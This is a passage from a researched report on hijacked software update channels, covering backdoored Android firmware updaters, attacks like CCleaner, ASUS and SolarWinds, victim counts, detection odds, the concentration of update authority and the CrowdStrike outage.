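Companies can limit their exposure by letting employees install only approved extensions, as the UAE Cyber Security Council (2024) recommends. This keeps out thousands of doubtful extensions but does not protect against a bad update to an approved one. Cyberhaven's extension was a security product that companies had chosen to install, so it would have been on their approved lists. In January 2025, Cyberhaven said it planned to host the extension itself, check its integrity on customers' computers and let customers control when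 they receive each new version.

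## How do updaters in cheap Android devices become backdoors?

Cheap Android phones, tablets and TV boxes contain code from several companies, any of which may be careless or malicious, and the owner usually knows only the brand. One of these companies often provides the firmware-over-the-air (FOTA) component, which updates the device's system software remotely. This component can install programs with system rights, and the owner normally can't remove the component.

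### Who supplies the software

The brand often doesn't make the device. BLU Products, a Florida phone company, has other firms make the phones it sells under its own name, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Finalizes Data Security Deal With Mobile Phone Maker BLU* (2018). The software combines Android's free source code with code from the chip maker. If the manufacturer wants an extra feature, such as face unlock, it may send the whole system image (the file containing the device's system software) to an outside developer. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) describes how the developer adds the feature and sends the image back.

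*Firmware over the air* (Džeriņš, 2017) explains that manufacturers can also outsource the updates. Even more parties may handle TV boxes. *Trojans All the Way Down* (Vasilyeva, 2024), a report from the security company HUMAN Security, notes that anyone can order unbranded boxes, add their own firmware and sell them.

### Adups and the text messages

In November 2016, the mobile security firm Kryptowire (2016) reported that several Android models, including the popular BLU R1 HD, were sending their owners' text messages, contacts and call histories to a server in Shanghai. The data went out through two system apps from Adups, the Chinese company that BLU had hired to deliver updates. (CISA's example of phones that sent records abroad every 72 hours evidently refers to this case.)

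Before sending anything, the phone fetched instructions from a server on what to collect. The reply that Kryptowire published requested every text message, but the server could apparently also have requested only messages from one number or containing a particular word. Adups could also install apps and run commands with system rights. Antivirus apps ignored all of this because they treated software shipped with a phone as safe.

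Adups said it had designed the software to filter junk texts and calls for other clients, and that an automatic update had "inadvertently" put it on BLU's phones, according to AFP's *Security firm says Chinese company collected phone users' texts* (2016). If so, the company that ran the update channel sent the wrong update itself, and nobody hijacked the channel.

### Gigaset's compromised update provider

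The FOTA company that served the German phone maker Gigaset seems to have been a victim itself. From 27 March to 7 April 2021, a pre-installed updater put malware on some older Gigaset phones, according to The Hacker News' *Gigaset Android Update Server Hacked to Install Malware on Users' Devices* (2021). Gigaset said someone had compromised a server at its outside update provider. Malwarebytes' *Pre-installed auto installer threat found on Android mobile devices in Germany* (2021) reports that the malware could open gaming websites, download more apps and send malicious WhatsApp messages, probably to infect other phones.

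The updater came from a company called Redstone. Malwarebytes classed it as risky software because it could install apps by itself, and also found it on other makers' devices. In a note Malwarebytes later added, Redstone also attributed the incident to a compromised update system.

Gigaset said the malware reached only phones whose users had not installed earlier updates. In BornCity's *Malware infection of Gigaset Android devices* (2021), the German blogger Günter Born doubted this because some owners said they had never refused an update. He also asked whether the updater had accepted unsigned packages or the attackers had obtained a signing key, which Gigaset did not specify in its statement.

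### Triada and Keenadu

Triada began in 2016 as malware that exploited flaws in older versions of Android. When Google made that harder, Triada's makers moved it into the system image. Google believes that an outside developer using the name Yehuo or Blazefire received images from manufacturers and returned them with Triada inside.

This version of Triada altered the function that apps use to write to the system log. Apps call that function many times a second, so Triada's code ran almost constantly and inside every app. From inside the Google Play app, it could install other apps as if they had come from Google's store. Its makers earned money from the advertisements those apps displayed.

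In February 2026, Kaspersky reported that a backdoor called Keenadu, found in tablets from several brands, altered the same function. Securelist's *Divide and conquer* explains that the malicious code was in the firmware's source repository, disguised as a component from the chip maker MediaTek. The finished firmware carried valid signatures, which an attacker who controlled only the update server could not have produced. Kaspersky therefore thinks that someone compromised an earlier stage and that the brands may not have known.

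The first firmware for one tablet, the Alldocube iPlay 50 mini Pro NFE, was clean, but every later version that Kaspersky examined, up to May 2024, contained Keenadu. Owners who started with the clean firmware therefore got the malware by following the usual advice to install updates.

Keenadu's command server sent no further malware until two and a half months after the backdoor first ran, so someone who tested a new tablet for a month would have missed its most harmful behavior. The later modules redirected searches, clicked on advertisements and falsely claimed credit for app installations. Keenadu checked each module for its makers' signature before running it. The Notepad++ updater lacked this kind of check until December 2025.

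### TV boxes that rent out their owners' internet

BADBOX is a network of cheap phones, tablets and TV boxes with a backdoor based on Triada. HUMAN Security's researchers bought one of the TV boxes, a T95, and found that it contacted a command server as soon as it started. Vasilyeva concludes that someone installs the backdoor after the devices are made and before they reach the sellers.

The operators used the devices to load hidden advertisements and create fake Gmail and WhatsApp accounts. They also sold access to the owners' internet connections as residential proxies. A proxy customer's traffic passes through the device and seems to come from an ordinary home, which helps criminals avoid blocks on suspicious addresses.

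BADBOX 2.0 also infected devices after purchase. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warns that some devices required their owners to download apps containing backdoors during set-up. In November 2026, HUMAN Security described BADBOX 3.0, which enrolled devices in 11 proxy networks, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup (2026).

Google exposed XCPE, a backdoor in Android TV boxes, the same month. It has high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor itself and sold access to criminals, according to Arntz's *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (2026). The criminals ran proxies and advertising fraud through the boxes, and Google also saw operators taking live screenshots and entering keystrokes. TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026) reports that the backdoor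 was in some of Videostrong's own models and in unbranded boxes.

### How many devices?

| Case | Where the fault lay | Published count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adups, 2016 | The FOTA company | About 120,000 | Affected BLU phones, according to BLU |
| Triada, 2017 | A developer used during manufacture | None from Google | |
| Gigaset, 2021 | The FOTA company's server | None from Gigaset | |
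| BADBOX, 2023 | The supply chain before sale | More than 74,000 | Devices on which HUMAN Security saw signs of infection |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | The supply chain, or apps added at set-up | About 1 million to over 10 million | Estimates by HUMAN Security and Google |
| Keenadu, 2026 | The firmware's source code | 13,715 | Kaspersky's users who encountered it or its modules |
| XCPE, 2026 | The manufacturer | More than 1.3 million | TV boxes in the network, according to Google |

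Adups claimed more than 700 million users, but that is the number of people whose devices it could update. The figure of 120,000 phones, which BLU gave The New York Times according to TechRadar's *Beware*, covers only one brand. Adups said it had made the software for other clients, so more phones probably ran it.

HUMAN Security could detect a BADBOX device only after it had contacted the command servers and begun sending fraudulent traffic, so 74,000 is a minimum for the number of infected devices. Kaspersky's figure for Keenadu excludes everyone who doesn't use its products, but includes people who encountered a Keenadu module in an ordinary app and whose firmware may have been clean.

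Estimates of how many devices BADBOX 2.0 infected are hard to reconcile. In March 2025, HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) described nearly 500,000 devices as almost half of the total, which implies about a million. The FBI wrote of "millions" in June, and Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) gave over 10 million in July. Growth can't explain much of the difference, because CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) dates Google's figure to April 2025. Google may have counted every device ever infected, or included related malware. None of these statements explains how the devices were counted, so the total could be anywhere between one and ten million.

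The main published figure for BADBOX 3.0 is a peak of 40 billion fraudulent advertising requests a day. The advertising fraud linked to the first BADBOX averaged 4 billion a day and involved up to 280,000 Android and Apple devices, or about 14,000 requests per device. At that rate, 40 billion requests would take 2.8 million devices. But BADBOX 3.0 also sent requests for advertisements that no device played, so the number of devices could be much lower.

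### Why owners can't remove the malware

A factory reset erases the owner's apps and data but leaves the system partition, the part of the storage that holds Android. Malware in that partition survives the reset and runs again when the device starts. XCPE could also restore itself from a separate partition if the owner uninstalled it.

Android's defences make preinstalled malware harder to remove. Kalinin's *Triada strikes back* explains that recent versions don't let even a user with full administrator rights change the system partition. This keeps malware in ordinary apps out of the partition, but it also protects malware that came with the device. In Keenadu's case, deleting the infected file would stop the tablet from starting.

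The owner therefore needs clean firmware, which normally arrives through the same updater. Malwarebytes found a way to disable the Gigaset updater, but the phone then couldn't receive the official fix, so owners had to turn the updater back on to check for one. A manufacturer could also send a clean update and later infect the device again. Technically skilled owners can sometimes install clean firmware by hand, but this can make the device unusable.

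Cleaning infected devices through the updater has worked when the manufacturer cooperated. Google gave manufacturers instructions for removing Triada, and they sent out clean system updates. Gigaset promised that infected phones would be cleaned automatically within eight hours, though Born cited a user whose browser still redirected to other sites after the malicious apps were gone. Alldocube eventually released firmware that Kaspersky confirmed was clean. But owners of an unbranded TV box may not be able to find out who made its firmware.

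### What courts, takedowns and certification achieved

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that BLU had failed to vet Adups and had left Adups' software on older phones without adequate oversight even after the data collection became public. BLU settled in 2018 and had to set up a security programme and accept outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The settlement made BLU responsible for its supplier but didn't bind Adups. Some newer Gigaset phones used Adups' update servers in 2021, according to comments that Born cites.

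Takedowns have mostly worked by cutting infected devices off from their operators. In 2025, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, took over several of the domains that BADBOX 2.0 devices contacted for instructions. Nearly 500,000 devices then connected to Shadowserver instead of the criminals. That is about half of all infected devices by HUMAN Security's estimate, but under 5% by Google's.

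HUMAN Security also blocked the fraudulent advertising traffic until the operators stopped sending it. Google sued the operators in a New York federal court in July 2025, but HUMAN Security had already noted that they lived in countries without extradition treaties. By November 2026, BADBOX 3.0 was running the largest documented advertising fraud by daily requests. HUMAN Security says it has disrupted this version too and expects the operators to adapt again.

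The action against XCPE went further because Google could punish the manufacturer. Google banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and worked with partners to take down the domains and servers behind the backdoor. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that the takedown also cut off malware that had been reaching at least 10 million other devices. But the backdoor remains in the boxes' firmware, and Arntz warns that other criminals could exploit it.

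HUMAN Security advises people to buy only devices that Google has certified. This is sensible, since Google says all the BADBOX 2.0 devices were uncertified. However, the XCPE boxes had passed certification. Videostrong hid the malicious code and loaded it only after a box's first start, and Google's tests did not catch it. Google has since changed its review process and strengthened its firmware checks.

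### Compared with office computers

An attacker can keep control of a cheap Android device much longer than of a typical office PC. A clean update probably removed the M.E.Doc backdoor from most computers within days in May 2017. Alldocube's tablets had infected firmware by August 2023, and in 2026 Kaspersky described the clean versions as recent.

Most cheap Android devices give an attacker little computing power or access to company networks. A TV box has a slow processor and little memory, and it rarely holds passwords for a company's network. NotPetya reached more than 40,000 machines from one Merck server with M.E.Doc, but a box in a living room seldom offers such a route. Some devices are more useful to an attacker. HUMAN Security found BADBOX devices on the networks of American public schools, and phones receive login codes by text message, which the BADBOX operators could steal to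 open WhatsApp accounts.

A TV box's internet connection is often its most valuable part to criminals. CyberSec24's *GreedyRat Botnet Hijacks Android TV Boxes for Bandwidth* (2026) describes malware that typically runs six to eight bandwidth-sharing programs on each box. The United States accounts for only 4.2% of the network's observed requests but supplies the most bandwidth and revenue, so a box's location matters more than its computing speed.

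Attackers may also have to share these devices or defend them from rivals. BADBOX installed Keenadu modules on some devices, and Videostrong's customers added their own backdoors. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in January 2026, the operators of Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million infected devices, shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. If the screenshot is genuine, they may have been able to send commands to millions of devices that someone else had infected.

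## How many victims did these attacks reach, and why were so few used?

In most of the attacks on office and home computers, the attackers used only a tiny share of the machines that ran their code. After the 3CX attack, for example, Kaspersky (2023) saw infected copies of the 3CX app worldwide but found the attackers' final backdoor on fewer than ten machines. MITRE ATT&CK lists a common pattern in which attackers spread malware widely and go further with only some victims.

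The table compares the main cases. Where investigators gave no figure, the cell is empty.

| Attack | Potential users | Received the malicious version | Received the second stage | Share used | How the attackers selected | Time hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | About 80% of Ukrainian businesses | More than 2,000 companies hit by NotPetya | | | No selection known | About 10 weeks, with gaps |
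| CCleaner, 2017 | 130 million | 2.27 million downloads | 40 PCs | 0.0018% | Lists on the command server, mainly of company domains | 4 weeks |
| ASUS, 2018 | | At least 70,000 computers, perhaps over a million | | | About 600 hardware addresses inside the malware | About 5 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 33,000 customers | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | About 0.6% | By organisation, after the backdoor had reported | About 3 months |
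| 3CX, 2023 | 600,000 customers | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of customers | Fewer than 10 machines seen by Kaspersky | | Apparently a preference for cryptocurrency companies | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Notepad++, 2025 | | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky | | | Probably by internet address, before sending anything | About 6 months |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | | Several thousand attempts seen by Kaspersky | About a dozen machines | A few tenths of 1% | Details that the first stage collected | 4 weeks |
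| AOMEI, 2026 | | | | | Whoever checked in, except computers that seemed to be in China | Minutes at a time, over about 3 months |
| cPGuard, 2026 | | About 2,950 servers | | | No selection known | Up to 12 hours |

The shares are not directly comparable because the SolarWinds figure counts customers, each of which may have thousands of computers, while the CCleaner figure counts individual PCs. The 3CX row has no share because one figure counts customers and the other counts machines at a single security firm's clients.

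A program's user count is a poor guide to how many machines an attack reaches. CCleaner had 130 million users, including 15 million on Android, according to *Avast reckons CCleaner malware infected 2.27M users* (2017). Fewer than 2% of all users downloaded the malicious version, which was available for four weeks and infected only 32-bit Windows machines.

### What the numbers count

Some of the largest published figures come from misreading download counts. CCleaner had been downloaded 2 billion times since it first appeared, and Avast complained that many articles implied the attack had affected 2 billion users, with 5 million more every week.

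Avast's count of 1.65 million PCs that reported to the CCleaner attackers' server may be inaccurate for a different reason. Avast treated each hardware address as one PC, so it would count several PCs as one if they had the same address, like those with the Huawei modem on the ASUS target list. It could also count a PC with several network adapters more than once if the PC reported different addresses at different times.

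Security firms see only their own customers, who are not a random sample. About 18% of Kaspersky's customers with the ASUS malware were in Russia and 5% were in the United States, while about 15% of Symantec's customers with the malware were in the United States.

A sample of antivirus users can be useless for counting the victims of a second stage sent to only a few companies. Avast first announced that no CCleaner user had received a second stage, based on the 30% of users who also ran its antivirus software. If each of the 40 PCs that received it had a 30% chance of running that software, the chance that none of them did would be 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. So either the software failed to detect the second stage, or the targeted companies rarely used Avast. In both cases, scaling up the count from Avast's users would have given an incorrect estimate of zero.

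Estimates also change as better records turn up, as Avast's did for CCleaner. SecurityWeek reports that early accounts of the SolarWinds attack gave more than 250 breached organisations, but the US government later identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, close to SolarWinds' own estimate. SolarWinds objected that news reports had used its figure of 18,000 possible victims as the number of customers hacked.

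### Most machines were of no interest

The simplest explanation for using so few machines is that most victims didn't have what the attackers wanted. The ASUS attackers put a target list in the malware, so they had chosen their targets before the update arrived. Home computers rarely hold secrets that interest a spy, and consumers owned 80% of the infected ASUS machines that Symantec saw.

In the DAEMON Tools attack, about 10% of the affected systems belonged to organisations. If Kaspersky saw 3,000 machines, about 300 of them were in organisations, and the attackers chose a dozen. Ignoring home users would explain a tenfold reduction, but not why the attackers also passed over 24 of every 25 machines in organisations.

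Attackers can also narrow an attack by choosing a product used mainly by their targets. ESET (2026) reports that OceanLotus, a spying group, replaced updates on the server of FireAnt Metakit, a Vietnamese platform for stock investors, from late 2025 until March 2026. The group seems to have been after investors, so nearly every user was a possible target. The NotPetya attackers gained a similar advantage in Ukraine by hijacking M.E.Doc's updates.

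The CCleaner attackers added companies to their targets as they found them among the infected machines, so they probably weren't working from a fixed list. They left the government and bank computers in their database alone, perhaps because they didn't care about those organisations or didn't have time to get to them.

### Too few people to use more

Typing errors in the DAEMON Tools attack and office-hours logins to the CCleaner server suggest that several attackers did some of their work by hand.

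A shortage of staff could explain only indirectly why just 40 PCs received the CCleaner second stage. A script sent it automatically and could as easily have sent it to a million PCs, but someone then has to explore each company's network and decide what to steal. If that takes two working days per PC, one person could deal with 40 PCs in 80 working days but would need about 13,000 years for 1.6 million. Sending the second stage to PCs that nobody has time to use gains the attackers nothing and gives defenders more chances to find it.

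### How long can an attack stay secret?

Kaspersky thinks the Notepad++ attackers sent their malware only to chosen targets to avoid losing access to the update channel. A simple model shows why the number of machines matters.

Suppose that each machine with active malware independently leads to the attack's discovery at a rate of *r* per day. The chance that one machine has not given the attack away after *t* days is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that none of *n* machines has is e^(−*nrt*). Adding up this probability over all times gives the average wait until discovery, which is 1/(*nr*) days.

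The table uses an invented rate of one in 10,000 per day.

| Active machines | Average time to first discovery | Chance of staying secret for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 days (27 years) | 99.7% |
| 40 | 250 days | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 minutes | Practically none |

In every row, the number of machines multiplied by the average time is 10,000 machine-days. Attackers who use more machines can therefore expect the same total time, but less of it on each machine. Spies need weeks or months on the same machines to read documents and move through a network, so they do better with a few machines. Attackers who want to destroy data need each machine only briefly, so they lose little by using them all.

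The model makes three assumptions that real attacks break:

- All machines have the same constant rate. In practice, a company with its own security staff is more likely to notice malware than a family is.
- Discoveries are independent. But thousands of machines may run the same antivirus product, and if it misses the malware on one, it will probably miss it on the rest. A large attack can then last much longer than the formula predicts.
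- The first discovery ends the attack. In late September 2025, a user in Taiwan submitted the address of a malicious Notepad++ update to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. The attackers continued for another month. AOMEI's attackers also struck at least twice more after the company received its first warning.

Nobody knows the true rate of discovery per machine-day, because it depends on what the malware does and whose machines it is on. Two cases suggest the range. Morphisec alerted Avast to the malicious CCleaner 28 days after its release, according to SC Media. If an average of 800,000 machines were infected during that time, the malware ran for about 22 million machine-days before the alert. cPGuard's maker says it noticed the attack on its 2,950 servers within 12 hours, after fewer than 1,500 machine-days. One discovery is a very weak basis for estimating a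 rate, but these two figures differ by a factor of about 15,000. CCleaner's first stage only sent a description of the machine, while the cPGuard malware collected passwords from professionally run servers.

The hijacking of axios, a code library that many programmers build into their software, also ended quickly. Google reports that attackers published versions that installed a backdoor, and that these were gone from the npm registry within three hours. Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times in an average three hours, though many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

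The ASUS malware largely avoided the risk described by the formula because it was active on so few machines. The half a million computers where it stayed inactive would have added very little to the chance that someone noticed strange behaviour, so *n* was at most the few hundred targets. But the altered program was still on every infected computer, and Kaspersky found the attack by analysing its files.

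### Why NotPetya was different

None of the three reasons for restraint applied to NotPetya. Its makers wanted to damage organisations throughout Ukraine, so almost any machine there was a useful target. The malware spread and ran without an operator, and it finished within about an hour of infecting a machine. All three explanations therefore fit NotPetya equally well, and the case doesn't help determine which matters most.

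The operators of BADBOX controlled cheap Android devices for long periods and had to avoid losing them, but still used them in large numbers because they made money from every internet connection they could rent out. This suggests that the value of each machine to the attacker matters more than secrecy. Spies leave most machines alone mainly because they have no use for them, and also because using them would risk discovery.

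### The hijacks that nobody found

These attacks are known only because someone caught them, and broad, noisy attacks are easier to catch. If attackers carried out ten broad hijacks and ten narrow ones, and investigators found nine of the broad ones but only two of the narrow ones, most published cases would be broad even though the two kinds were equally common. Most known attacks on office software are narrow despite this bias, so narrow attacks probably make up an even larger share of all attacks than of known ones. The undiscovered narrow attacks have probably also lasted longer. Destructive attacks on the scale of NotPetya could hardly go unnoticed, so they are probably as rare as they seem.

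Within the known cases, the bias runs the other way. Discovery may have stopped the CCleaner and 3CX attacks just as their later stages were starting, before the attackers had used as many machines as they meant to. Counts from a single security firm also miss victims elsewhere. But for CCleaner, these errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that few victims were used. Even ten times as many second-stage machines would have been only 400 out of 2.27 million downloads, or about one in 5,700.

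## How many update channels can run code on most computers?

Known hijacks of updates for office and home software reached at most a few million machines. Microsoft, Apple and Google can each send new code to more than a billion machines. No public report describes an attacker taking over one of their main update channels from inside the company.

An organisation has code-execution authority over a machine if it can run new code there without the user approving it each time. In a 2016 Ars Technica essay, the security researcher Leif Ryge explains that a malicious update gains all the authority of the program it claims to update. If that program has only an ordinary user's rights, the update can read that user's files. A fake operating system update can take over every application on the machine and copy its encryption keys.

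### Billions of devices and a few companies

The companies count different things in their own figures. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that more than 1.6 billion Windows devices were active each month. In January, Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices, including watches and tablets as well as phones and computers. Google counts users, and Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that five Google products had more than 3 billion each. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) lists Android and Chrome among them.

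| Channel | Latest count | What the new code can change | Who holds the signing keys | Can the owner delay updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Update | 1.6 billion devices | The whole system | Microsoft | Yes, by pausing them |
| Apple's system updates | 2.5 billion devices | The whole system | Apple | Yes, by turning off automatic updates |
| Google's Android apps and system modules | Over 3 billion users | Parts of the system, with elevated rights | Google (the phone's maker signs the rest of the system) | For ordinary apps, but hardly for system services |
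| Chrome | Over 3 billion users | The browser, and often more on Windows, where the updater can have system rights | Google | Companies can, but home users have no simple setting |
| Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat | No reliable total | The whole system | Each distribution | Yes, the administrator usually decides |
| PC makers' updaters | No published totals | Often the whole system, including firmware | Each maker | Usually, or the owner can remove the updater |

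Microsoft, Apple and Google therefore have this authority over nearly all personal computers except the small share that run Linux. Control over phone updates is less concentrated. Android had about 70% of the world's mobile market in January 2026, according to StatCounter figures cited by Expanded Ramblings (2026), and iPhones make up nearly all the rest. But Android phones sold in mainland China generally come without Google's services and get updates from makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi. If a fifth of the world's phones are in China and 77% of those run Android, about 15% of all phones get their updates from neither Google nor Apple. The three American companies and perhaps five Chinese phone makers would then control update channels to almost every personal computer and phone.

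Most machines accept code from several of these organisations. A Lenovo laptop with Chrome takes updates from Microsoft, Google and Lenovo, and a Samsung phone takes them from Google and Samsung. A single organisation may also have several keys that work independently. Ryge counted nine on his Debian computer. Anyone who held one of them and could intercept his updates could have run code on it with full rights.

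The organisations also depend on each other. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes Secure Boot, a feature that lets a PC start only with trusted, signed software. The PC's maker controls its main key, but Microsoft holds the keys for changing the list of trusted software and for signing the boot loaders of Windows and other systems. Microsoft's original certificates were due to expire in June and October 2026, so it arranged to replace them through Windows Update, and most owners didn't have to do anything. On PCs that run both Windows and Linux, Windows also updates the certificates that Linux relies on, according to a notice that itelio (2025) reposted.

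PC makers can also reach their customers through Microsoft's channel, so counting channels can understate the number of organisations that can run code on a PC. GNU Project's *Proprietary Back Doors*, a page by campaigners against proprietary software, reports that HP used Windows Update in 2025 to put a program on people's computers. The campaigners call the program spyware, which may be unfair.

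### The long tail of smaller updaters

An ordinary PC also has updaters for programs such as its PDF reader, video-call app, printer software and text editor. Each updater lets another company run code on the machine, sometimes with system privileges.

Some of these updaters have had very weak checks. Schneier's *Hijacking the PC Update Process* quotes researchers who examined the updaters that PC makers installed in 2016. Every maker they examined included at least one by default, and the researchers broke all of them, some more badly than others. They often found such updaters even on Microsoft's Signature Edition PCs, which were sold as free of unwanted software. The makers have had ten years to improve, but the Notepad++ and AOMEI attacks show that some popular programs still lacked basic checks in 2025 and 2026.

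Many vendors don't write their own updater. Mac developers often use Sparkle, for instance, so a flaw in how it checked signatures could weaken the update channels of many applications until each developer shipped the corrected version. An attacker would still need a way to deliver a false update to each program's users.

The known hijacks came from this tail. CCleaner, Notepad++, AOMEI Backupper, eScan and cPGuard are all fairly specialised products. ASUS is one of the larger PC makers, but even a million infected ASUS computers would be only one in 1,600 of today's Windows devices. An attacker who wants to enter a particular computer can choose the weakest updater on it, and has little reason to attack Microsoft's if hijacking a text editor's is enough.

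### Why is no hijack of the largest channels known?

The clean record is weaker evidence of good security than it seems. Suppose Microsoft, Apple and Google have each run their channels for 20 years without a known hijack, or 60 years in total. If attackers had a 1% chance of hijacking each company's channel in any one year, the chance of 60 clean years would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The record makes a risk above 5% a year unlikely, but we can hardly use it to tell 1% from 0.01%. It would also miss any hijack that nobody noticed.

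Some of the companies' protections are public. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that a device installing an update sends Apple's authorisation server a list of cryptographic measurements, one for each part of the update. The server approves the installation only if Apple currently allows that version. This blocks rollback attacks, and it means that an attacker with a stolen signing key would also need the server's approval to install a malicious system.

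Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* says that every production version of the company's Android apps and system modules released after 1 May 2026 has an entry in a public log that nobody can alter or delete from. If a file has a valid Google signature but no entry, Google did not intend to release it. According to Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*, the log can expose even an attacker who has obtained the signing key.

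The log would make it much riskier to send a special version to a few people, as the Notepad++ attackers did. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, writing as one of the people behind the log, says it makes covert distribution infeasible. That seems too strong, because someone has to compare the file on a phone with the log, and few owners will. The log also records what Google's release process approved, so if an intruder altered the program before release, as happened at SolarWinds, the malicious version would get a proper entry. Everyone would then receive the same file, but it could still contain a hidden list of targets like the one in the ASUS malware.

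After the spying malware Flame imitated Windows Update, Microsoft restricted the service to a dedicated certificate. Microsoft also says that the cryptography in Windows has US government certification. That certification covers whether the algorithms and modules meet a standard, not how many employees must approve a signature. Keeping the key in special hardware isn't enough protection either, as the 2008 break-in at Red Hat's signing system showed. Red Hat told customers that those using its own update network were not at risk, so this was a near miss rather than a hijack.

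In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that hackers it linked to China had used one of its keys to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations. That key could not approve Windows updates, but the theft showed that even Microsoft could lose an important signing key. A supposed leak in 2016 was less serious than first reported. Schneier (2016), in *Microsoft Accidentally Leaks Key to Windows Backdoor*, wrote that the company had exposed the key to Secure Boot, but a reader soon pointed out that no key had leaked.

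Linux came closest to a disaster in 2024, when someone added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool that most distributions include. Schneier (2024) notes in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that the attacker had manipulated the tool's unpaid maintainer, and that a volunteer found the backdoor by luck. Otherwise, the distributions would have signed the backdoored tool themselves and sent it out as a normal update, so better protection of their signing keys would not have helped.

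Governments can also try to force a vendor to sign an update, without breaking into its systems. In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple sign an update that would disable a protection on an iPhone. Ryge observed that the FBI could have paid anyone to write the software, but only Apple could provide the signature. The FBI dropped the demand after finding another way into the phone. A secret order like this would leave no sign of a break-in, and davek lists such orders among the threats the log should expose.

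### Are fewer channels safer?

Security researchers have argued about the dangers of uniform software for more than 20 years. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. In *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Aucsmith, Geer explains that an infected computer starts attacking others, and that malware spreads most easily when computers are all alike. He concludes that only diverse systems can prevent a chain reaction. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) renews the argument, noting that a flaw in one dominant program can expose millions of machines at once.

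Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. He pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible, even though doing so would keep a design defect from grounding the whole fleet. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten unrelated operating systems would limit a typical attack to about a tenth of an organisation, but thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier partly changed his mind about the 2003 report he had co-written. He now thought that experts could protect one system better than less skilled staff could protect two. He also noted that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because of these differences.

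A computer's defences protect it much less against a hijacked update than against a worm, because firewalls and antivirus programs normally let signed updates through. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures*, written after a faulty CrowdStrike update had disabled Windows computers, argues that one misbehaving machine is easier to spot among identical ones. That doesn't help if a hijacked update changes all of them in the same way, because none stands out.

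Schneider (2008), reporting on a workshop for the US Air Force in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, says that a uniform system helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can set up one configuration well. Uniformity makes attacks on programming errors worse, but software can counter some of these by randomly varying its memory layout on each machine. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, therefore called the usual warning about monocultures misleading.

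Hijacked updates fit best into the workshop's remaining category, attacks that exploit trust in another machine. Random memory layouts don't stop them, because the updater runs the attacker's program as it would any other update. The workshop concluded that these attacks would need some other defence.

Choosing how to update computers is partly a choice between frequent small failures and rare large ones. The table uses invented risks to compare four ways of updating a billion computers.

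| Arrangement | Yearly risk per channel | Chance of at least one hijack a year | Computers exposed per hijack | Average exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel for all computers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Ten channels, each for a tenth of the computers | 0.1% | 1% | 100 million | 1 million |
| The same ten channels, less well defended | 0.5% | 5% | 100 million | 5 million |
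| Ten channels, all accepted by every computer | 0.1% | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |

Dividing the computers among ten equally secure channels leaves the average number compromised unchanged but makes the worst case ten times smaller. If the smaller vendors are less careful, the average rises. The worst arrangement is for every computer to accept updates from all the channels. Real PCs partly resemble this, since each accepts updates from a large vendor and many smaller ones. Removing unneeded updaters therefore lowers the risk whichever side is right about monocultures. Moving their programs into Microsoft's or Apple's channel would replace many weak checks with stronger ones but also make a failure at either company more damaging.

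Ryge suggests requiring keys held by many people in different countries, which would keep a few large channels without relying on one company. 4brad's *The giant security hole in auto-updating software* similarly recommends signatures from several parties. If attackers had a 0.1% chance of compromising each of two signers in a year, independently, they would have a one-in-a-million chance of compromising both. But the second signer would have to build its own copy of the program from source code and compare the results, and this check would not reveal a backdoor already in the source code.

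## How fast does an update spread, and do staged rollouts slow an attack?

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That is more computers than any known hijack of office or home software has reached. The crash was an accident, but an attacker's update could have spread in the same way.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC on 19 July. Machines that came online after that were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. The update could have hit more machines at another hour, because it was just after midnight in New York and early morning in western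 Europe, when many office computers are off.

### Why CrowdStrike's update skipped the usual stages

CrowdStrike sends two kinds of updates to its monitoring program, which it calls the sensor. New versions of the sensor go first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The July update was the other kind, a file of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike used these files to react quickly to new threats, so it released them without stages. It regarded them as configuration data rather than code.

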